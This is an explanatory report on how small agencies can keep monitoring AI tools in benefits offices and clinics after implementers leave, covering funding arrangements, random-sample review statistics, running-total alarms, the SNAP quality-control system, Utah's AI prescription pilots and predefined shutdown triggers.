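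Any provider that evaluates its own product has an incentive to find that it works. The provider also sees little of what happens to people after the system produces an output. And a government may reasonably object to a foreign company holding its citizens' medical records for as long as the contract lasts.

An agency can avoid some of this by running the monitoring software on a server in the country and sending the provider only counts and error messages. Australia's standard requires agencies to ensure that suppliers do not use agency data to improve their own products, and a contract elsewhere could copy that rule. Remote monitoring is a good way to get engineering help, but it is a poor way to learn about harm because the agency would still have to find out which decisions were wrong.

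### A shared team, as HISP provides for DHIS2

Countries that cannot each afford a specialist could share one. This is roughly how HISP supports DHIS2, the health reporting software, through 23 local groups in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. Seventy-five countries use DHIS2 at national scale. According to HISP's article for Data4SDGs, the groups have for more than a decade helped ministries set up and run their national systems, and have trained ministry teams to take them over.

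An implementer's departure does less damage under this arrangement because some of the people who know the software work elsewhere. A ministry that loses its one trained officer can ask the regional group for help while it trains another. For AI, a shared team could maintain test cases in local languages, test new models before clinics use them, and pass warnings between countries. HISP's informal survey after the US aid cuts found national systems still online, which is encouraging, though HISP was reporting on its own work.

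Monitoring AI would be harder than supporting DHIS2. DHIS2 is one program that many countries use for similar reports, whereas a region's agencies might have twenty AI tools from twenty suppliers. DHIS2 also mostly adds up figures from clinics, and Data4SDGs notes that such systems cost less to scale and maintain than those used with individual patients. Checking an AI tool's advice to patients takes clinicians as well as engineers. HISP has a funding problem too, since it still depends on global health funders.

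A regional AI team could start with one type of tool, such as TB screening software, where the countries have similar needs and can share X-rays with known results. If member governments paid even a small part of the cost, the team would be less likely to shut down if one donor withdrew. Each country should keep the power to stop its own system, because a regional committee would be slow and would not be accountable to the patients.

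### Making the funder pay for years

In fairness, the organisation that paid to introduce a system should help pay for its consequences. The funder usually has more money than the agency, and the cost is modest if planned for. Horizon 1000, the clinic programme of OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, has an average budget of $50,000 per clinic. Setting aside 5% of that each year would give each clinic $2,500 a year for monitoring, or $12.5 million across the programme over five years, a quarter of its budget. Funders might prefer to equip another 250 clinics with that money, but those clinics would also need someone to pay for monitoring when the programme ended.

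A longer obligation also has drawbacks. A ministry that expects the funder to pay has less reason to create its own budget line, and reviewers who depend on the funder may hesitate to report that its flagship project is failing. The funder can also change its mind. The US government did so in 2025, and a promise from it to pay for monitoring until 2030 would have been worth nothing.

The funder therefore has to give up control of the money before the implementer leaves. The funder could pay it into a trust that releases a fixed sum every year, with trustees who include neither the funder nor the system's managers. The agency's share of the cost could start at zero and rise by a fifth each year, so over five years the trust would need to pay the equivalent of three years' monitoring costs. If the government does not pay its share in the second year, that is an early warning that the system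 may not last.

### No local monitoring, no deployment

The strictest option is to keep the system out of service until the agency can monitor it alone. This gives the implementer and funder a strong reason to build local capacity, because they cannot launch without it. It is also easiest to insist on monitoring before anyone depends on the tool, because stopping it becomes hard once an office has reorganised its work around it.

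But lacking a useful tool can harm people, just as using a bad one can. Suppose a group of clinics could use a tool that prevents 400 treatment failures a year while it works properly and causes 400 extra failures a year once it goes wrong. The clinics could start now without monitoring, and nobody would notice a fault. Or they could first spend a year preparing to monitor the tool, and would then find and repair a fault within three months.

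| Treatment failures prevented over five years | Start now, unmonitored | Wait a year, then monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never goes wrong | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| The tool goes wrong after two years of use | −400 | 1,400 |

Waiting means 400 more treatment failures if the tool never goes wrong, but leaves patients far better off if it goes wrong after two years. With these figures, waiting is better if the chance of such a fault is above about 18%. Providers replace models and agencies change forms often enough that the chance is probably higher than that for many tools. The answer would change if the tool's benefits were much larger than the harm it could do, or if preparing took four years instead of one. The comparison also assumes that the tool works, and the trial at Penda could not establish that patients did better.

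An agency should be much less willing to run a fraud-scoring system unmonitored than a tool that reminds a nurse to check a child's breathing. Delaying a fraud score mostly costs the government money, while a faulty score can take away a family's income. Where a country has hardly any clinicians, even a mediocre reminder may be better than none.

In most cases the agency can start with ten clinics instead of choosing between all of them and none. It can do this while the implementer is still present, with local reviewers, a trust that already holds the reviewers' fees, and a manager who has practised switching the tool off. Patients in those clinics benefit at once. If the reviewers stop work when the implementer's staff step back, the agency finds out with ten clinics running instead of a thousand, and can delay the expansion while the implementer is still under contract.

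## What monitoring can a small local team run by itself?

Two part-time reviewers can monitor a large service fairly well if they check a small random sample carefully and leave most other cases alone. Suppose a district benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month across twelve branches. An AI tool reads each claim and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker decides. The team that deployed the tool has left. The reviewers are experienced caseworkers who no longer handle live claims, and neither can program.

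Their month might look like this. The times are guesses, which the office should replace after timing a few dozen real reviews.

| Task | Amount per month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, reviewed blind | 150 cases at 20 minutes | 50 |
| Extra cases from small groups | 60 cases at 20 minutes | 20 |
| Second reading by the other reviewer | 30 cases at 20 minutes | 10 |
| Calls or visits to claimants | 10 households at 1 hour | 10 |
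| Rerunning the test cases | Once | 4 |
| Counting overrides, appeals and missing reports | Weekly | 6 |
| Writing up and meeting the manager | Once | 8 |
| Total | | 108 |

That is 54 hours a month each, or about a day and a half a week. If an hour costs the office $10, the routine costs $1,080 a month, or 11 cents per decision. In a clinic the reviewers may have to be doctors, and at $40 an hour it would cost 43 cents per decision. Penda's model cost about four cents per patient, so checking an AI tool can cost more than running it.

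### Drawing the cases and hiding the answers

The reviewers should draw the 150 cases from the office's own register of claims, because the tool's log would omit any claim the tool had lost. They should number the month's decisions and use a spreadsheet to select cases at random, because people who choose files by hand tend to take the ones that are easy to find.

A clerk then hides the tool's recommendation and the caseworker's decision from the reviewer, who decides the claim from the same documents. The clerk compares the answers only after the reviewer has decided, because a reviewer who has already seen "refuse" on the screen is likely to find reasons to refuse.

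The monitoring includes ten calls or visits a month because a tidy file can still be wrong, as the study in Kano suggested. Ten households are too few for a reliable error rate, but they can show the reviewers what kinds of facts are missing from the files.

### How much can 150 cases show?

Start with the happy result, in which the reviewers find no harmful errors at all. If a share *p* of all decisions is harmful, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

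$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no harm in 100 randomly drawn cases, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate is about 3%, which in this office would be 300 harmful decisions a month. With 150 such cases, the bound is 2%. The bound accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers who define harm too narrowly. A narrow definition may be why Penda's first audit looked so clean.

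Usually there will be some errors, and the office will want to know whether they are becoming more common. The number of cases needed to detect a rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is roughly:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

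| Rise in the error rate | Cases needed | Months at 150 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 1 |
| 2% to 4% | 390 | 3 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 540 | 4 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 9 to 10 |

A small team can detect a severe failure within a month, but it needs most of a year to detect a modest change in a system that was already good. The formula assumes that the office knows its normal error rate. If the office has only one earlier sample for comparison, it needs about 340 cases in each sample to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. This is a good reason to start the reviews at least three months before the implementer leaves.

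The office needs to decide how many errors should trigger an alarm. With a normal error rate of 5%, it would expect seven or eight errors in 150 cases, and thirteen is a sensible trigger. A system with the normal error rate would reach thirteen by chance in about 4% of months, while a system whose error rate had doubled would reach it in about 75% of months.

Sampling can easily miss rare harms. Suppose one decision in 2,000 mistakenly cuts off a family's entire income, which here means five families a month. A month's sample has only a 7% chance of including any such case, and a year's 1,800 cases have a 59% chance. Finding them with a larger sample would mean reading many more files. The reviewers would do better to search the records for signs of severe harm, such as a family applying for emergency food within a month of a refusal, and read all of those files.

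### Counting small groups fairly

If seasonal workers make 5% of the claims, each month's random sample will contain seven or eight of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. The extra 60 cases a month bring the total to about 200 seasonal workers over three months, enough to estimate an error rate of 12% to within about 4.5 percentage points. The next quarter's extra cases could come from people who apply in a minority language, or from refusals.

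The extra cases must not distort the overall rate. Suppose the tool and caseworkers are wrong about 12% of seasonal workers and 4% of everyone else. If the reviewers simply pool all 210 cases, they will get an error rate of about 6.6%, because seasonal workers make up a third of the pile. The correct figure weights each group by its share of the claims:

$$0.05 \times 12\% + 0.95 \times 4\% = 4.4\%$$

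For the monthly alarm it is simpler to count only the 150 random cases.

### A running total for slow changes

A modest rise can stay below thirteen errors every month for a long time. A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have long used to spot a machine going slowly out of adjustment, adds the small excesses together. Each month the reviewers take the previous total, add the number of errors, subtract 9, and write zero if the result is negative:

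$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \text{errors}_t - 9)$$

Nine is between the 7.5 errors they would expect at the normal rate of 5% and the 11.25 at a rate of 7.5%. They raise the alarm when the total reaches 8. Here is an invented series in which the claim form changes at the end of April.

| Month | Errors in 150 cases | Running total | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 0 | |
| February | 9 | 0 | |
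| March | 6 | 0 | |
| April | 8 | 0 | |
| May | 11 | 2 | ■■ |
| June | 12 | 5 | ■■■■■ |
| July | 10 | 6 | ■■■■■■ |
| August | 12 | 9 | ■■■■■■■■■ Alarm |

No single month reached thirteen, and a manager looking at July might even have thought things were improving. The chart also shows roughly when the fault began. The total was last at zero in April, so the office should first check what changed around then.

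With these settings, a system whose error rate stays at 5% will cause a false alarm about once in eight years, and a rise to 7.5% will take about four months to detect on average. An alarm based on single months would need a threshold of fifteen errors to give about as few false alarms, and would take about six months to detect the same rise. Because the chart is designed to detect only deterioration, it treats a steady 5% as normal, even though that is 500 wrong decisions a month.

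### Test cases, overrides and silent branches

The office also needs a fixed set of test cases, perhaps 200 old claims whose correct answers experienced staff have agreed on. The set should include blank fields, local abbreviations and every language in which people apply. The reviewers run it after any change the provider announces, and once a month because some changes are unannounced. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

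Comparing the old and new models case by case is more useful than comparing their overall scores. Suppose a new model changes the answer on twelve of the claims, and ten of the changes are for the worse. The overall score might have fallen only from 92% to 88%, but if the new model were no worse than the old one, a split of ten to two or worse would occur only about 2% of the time. As Rao and colleagues point out, AI systems can also respond differently to the same input, so the reviewers should run each case three times before attributing a change to the update. If the provider still offers the old version, the office can keep using it and run the new one in shadow mode for a week.

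The branches can easily count how often caseworkers overrule the tool and how many appeals succeed. If caseworkers start overruling the tool less often, it may have improved, or they may have stopped thinking about its advice. The blind sample helps to tell which, because it also shows how many bad recommendations caseworkers let through. The reviewers should read every successful appeal and ask whether the same mistake could have affected anybody else. Australia's *Statement 38* also suggests considering anonymous feedback channels, which would suit a caseworker who distrusts the tool but has a manager who likes it.

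Every Monday each branch sends one line with its number of decisions, overrides and complaints, including zeros. If the line has not arrived by Tuesday noon, a spreadsheet cell turns red and a reviewer phones the branch. A branch that reports zero complaints may also need a call, depending on what is normal there. A branch that averages four complaints a month will have none in only about 2% of months, while one that averages one complaint a month will have none in 37% of months.

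### Two levels of review in US food assistance

The United States has used a much larger version of this routine on its food assistance programme, SNAP, in which states decide who is eligible and how much each recipient gets. The routine measures whether a decision was right, so it works the same way whether the decision came from a caseworker, a formula or an AI model.

State staff review a random sample of SNAP households each month and interview the participants. They review about 50,000 cases a year nationwide, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2023). APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a briefing from an association of state agencies, gives a figure of about 1,000 cases per state. The invented district would review 1,800 random cases a year, more than a typical state, although the states examine each case in far more detail. A sample's precision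 depends mainly on the number of cases in it and hardly at all on the size of the caseload, so a small district needs about as many cases as a large one to get the same precision.

Federal staff then review some of the same cases. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that the department combines both sets of findings using regression, a statistical method, to correct each state's figure. A simplified version would work for the district. Suppose its reviewers find 90 errors in 1,800 cases over a year, or 5%. Caseworkers from a neighbouring district decide 180 of those cases again and find 14 errors where the local reviewers had found 9. The difference is 2.8% of the 180 cases, and adding it to the local rate gives a fairer estimate of 7.8% for the whole year.

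In June, USDA (2026) announced a national error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. States with rates of 6% or higher must submit a plan to correct the causes. A new law will also require them to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

The payment error rate counts dollars, so a few large mistakes can outweigh hundreds of correct small payments, and it ignores monthly differences of up to $58. It also leaves out families whom a state wrongly turned away. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires a separate sample of "negative" cases, which include refusals, but only active cases count towards the rate. An office that copied this measure would miss wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt poor families most.

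SNAP also shows how a checking routine can become unreliable even though staff still complete the paperwork. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that in all eight states it visited, private consultants or state committees had looked for ways to minimize the errors that reviewers found, instead of reporting them. The states had a clear motive, because the department had paid more than $220 million in bonuses for accuracy and charged almost $27 million in penalties since 2004. The second level of review did not catch the problem, partly because federal staff had fully examined the review process in only three of the eight states in ten years.

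The department disputed several of these findings and questioned whether the auditors had understood its rules. But if the findings were broadly right, the national error rate of 3.2% for 2013, the lowest in the programme's history, was too low. Some of the rise from 3.2% to 10.62% may therefore reflect more honest counting, so it doesn't show that mistakes tripled. The new cost-sharing rule gives states a stronger reason to understate their errors than the old bonuses did.

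The district should not tie managers' bonuses or promotions to a low error rate, and the neighbouring caseworkers should choose which cases to recheck. Each quarter, the office can also mix a few old claims with known mistakes into the reviewers' pile. If reviewers find only two out of five, the low error rates from previous months are not very reliable. Somebody should also review the whole process every year. The Code of Federal Regulations sets a minimum of two state system reviews a year where practicable, and at that rate each of the fifty states would be reviewed once every 25 years.

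### Utah's shrinking physician checks

Utah has had to consider how quickly human checking can safely be reduced. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. Three of its pilots involve prescriptions. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for common medicines, Legion's renews psychiatric ones, and since October 2026 Nolla Health's has issued new prescriptions for acne treatments.

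| Physicians' role | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Review a sample | 5–10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |

Nolla's stages are given here as Bruce (2026) reported them in Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Bruce and Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, both put the end of the second stage at 500 patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, however, Nolla's chief medical adviser describes the stage as about 500 further patients after the first 100. Either way, by the rule for clean samples, the true rate of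 harm could still be about 3% if the first 100 patients come to no harm.

Starting with full review and relaxing it as evidence builds up is sensible, and a district could do the same with its first branches. In the final stage, though, the district's reviewers should fix the number of cases they check rather than the percentage. Checking 5% of 10,000 renewals means 500 reviews, but checking 5% of 200 means only ten, from which a physician would learn almost nothing.

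For Legion's pilot to advance, physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first test allows at most four disagreements. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 1% would pass it about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, so the test separates the two fairly well for only 250 cases. By contrast, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the rates that Doctronic must measure but sets no figure for any of them.

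Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually found the renewal appropriate. The agreement rate rises to 97% if approval by either physician is enough. Both rates would fail Legion's test, though the two companies handle different medicines.

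The remaining 9% are not necessarily all the AI's mistakes, since physicians also disagree with each other. But asking for a second opinion only when the first physician objects can raise the agreement rate and never lower it, even though a second physician might have objected to some renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

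The district's second readings avoid this bias because the 30 cases are chosen at random from the month's 150. Suppose that after five months, the two reviewers have both read 150 cases and agree on 141 of them, or 94%, but on only six of the 15 that at least one of them considered wrong. They then need to discuss the other nine, write down a rule for each kind of dispute, and let a third person settle what remains. Some disagreement will persist, but the office can accept this if the reviewers stay equally strict from month to month. It can check that they do by slipping ten old cases back into the pile. Otherwise, it could mistake a new reviewer's stricter judgments for a failing model.

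Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the whole idea of tapering, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of any sample, including the district's. Sampling measures how often a system is wrong but doesn't protect people whose cases aren't picked. When a decision could leave a family with no income, a caseworker should still decide every case before the decision takes effect. In Doctronic's pilot, pharmacists and patients can send any renewal to a physician, which gives people outside the sample some protection.

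### Can an AI model do the reviewing?

An AI model could read all 10,000 claims overnight for much less than two reviewers cost, so the office will surely be tempted to use one. Doctronic's agreement already provides for a language model to check every patient interaction, in addition to the samples that physicians review. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated checks as an open question in the field.

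Penda's tool uses AI to review other people's work, and it was useful even though it passed many notes that contained errors. Today's models are much stronger than the GPT-4o it used and would probably miss fewer errors, but they would still rely only on what someone typed into the file.

The district can measure how well its AI reviewer works without adding staff hours. Suppose the AI flags 400 of the month's 10,000 decisions as doubtful. The human reviewers check a random 50 of the flagged decisions and 100 of the others, instead of drawing all 150 cases from the full 10,000.

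| AI reviewer's verdict | Decisions | Checked by people | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 400 | 50 | 20 | 160 |
| Fine | 9,600 | 100 | 3 | 288 |

The AI is useful, since 40% of the decisions it flags are wrong and the reviewers could spend any spare hours checking them. But nearly two-thirds of the errors are among the decisions it cleared. If the office had checked only the flagged decisions, it would have estimated 160 errors a month instead of about 450. The estimate for the cleared decisions is also uncertain, because it is based on only three errors. The office should therefore keep most of the human checking on the cleared decisions and continue to calculate its alarm from a plain random sample.

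The office should test the AI reviewer separately in each language. Models learn from written text, and there is far less of it in many African and Indian languages than in English. An AI reviewer that does well on English claims may miss errors in the others, and a report on its average performance would hide the problem. The human reviewers can take 50 decisions in each language that they know to be wrong and count how many the AI catches. If it catches 45 in English and 30 in the local language, the office should shift its own checking towards the local language. Translating everything into English first is risky because the translation may change an important detail, such as turning a claimant's "sometimes" into "regularly", and someone reading only the English couldn't tell.

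It also helps to use a different company's model from the one that made the recommendation, although two models may have learned the same mistake from similar data. People still have to review some of the cleared cases, speak to some claimants and decide the right answers for the test cases. Somebody in the district also has to judge how much each error matters, because a model can count a late payment and a lost pension as one error each.

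### Deciding in advance when to stop

None of these numbers will protect anybody if the office waits until after the alarm to debate what to do. Doctronic's pilot in Utah is an example of how such a debate can go. Under the agreement, the state's AI office may end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes how, on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the board had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and the pilot continued while the two sides formed a working group.

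The officials may have been right to continue, since physicians were still checking the renewals. But without an agreed threshold, neither side had a number that would settle the matter. Companies and states also need to agree on who does the checking. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring. The district's office no longer has a company it can make responsible, so it has to write its own rules.

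| Trigger | First response | Switch the tool off if |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen errors in 150 cases, or a running total of 8 | Review another 150 random cases within two weeks | The new sample also has thirteen or more errors |
| The tool may have contributed to a death or left a household without income | Suspend it for that type of claim the same day | The reviewers cannot find the cause within a week |
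| A new model does clearly worse on the test cases | Stay with the old version | The provider has withdrawn the old version |
| A branch misses a weekly report | Phone the branch | It misses a second report (at that branch only) |
| The reviewers complete fewer than 100 blind reviews in a month | Tell the director and find a substitute | It happens again the next month |

The second sample in the first row keeps the office from switching off a healthy system because of bad luck. If the error rate is still 5%, one sample will contain thirteen or more errors about once in 26 tries, and two in a row will do so about once in 675. The extra reviews take 50 hours, so the office needs to budget for overtime. A system that drifts only slightly may pass the second test, but the running total will then probably raise the alarm again. After two such alarms within a year, the reviewers should look for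 a cause even if no sample contains thirteen errors.

The rule in the last row matters most once the implementer has left. Without it, the tool would keep running after the reviewers had resigned or a manager had moved them to other work. The rule also gives managers who like the tool a reason to protect the reviewers' time.

*Statement 38* requires agencies to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Every branch therefore needs a page of instructions for working without the tool, as well as the named official and deputy who can stop it. Switching the tool off completely takes a lot of staff time, and switching off part of it is often enough. For example, the office might switch off only the recommendations to refuse, or only those for claims with a blank field.

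The office should also help the people whom the tool has already harmed. In the series above, the alarm came in August and the running total was last at zero in April, so the office has about 40,000 decisions to consider. If 15% of them were refusals, rechecking all 6,000 at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or more than eighteen months of the reviewers' normal time. Rechecking takes far less time if many of the errors share a cause. Suppose 18 of the 45 errors that the reviewers found from May to August involve the same blank field, and a search of the register finds 1,600 claims with that field blank. Checking those would take about 530 hours. For families in urgent need, the office should restore payments before doing the paperwork. It should write in plain language to everyone else it refused in those months and offer a review.

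Staff need to practise these procedures, because the people who wrote the instructions will leave too. Twice a year, one branch should repeat two tasks from the handover test: working without the tool for half a day, and listing every claim that an invented fault would have affected. The office should record how long it takes for every caseworker to switch to the paper procedure. Holding one of the drills while the named official is on holiday would show whether the deputy's password works.
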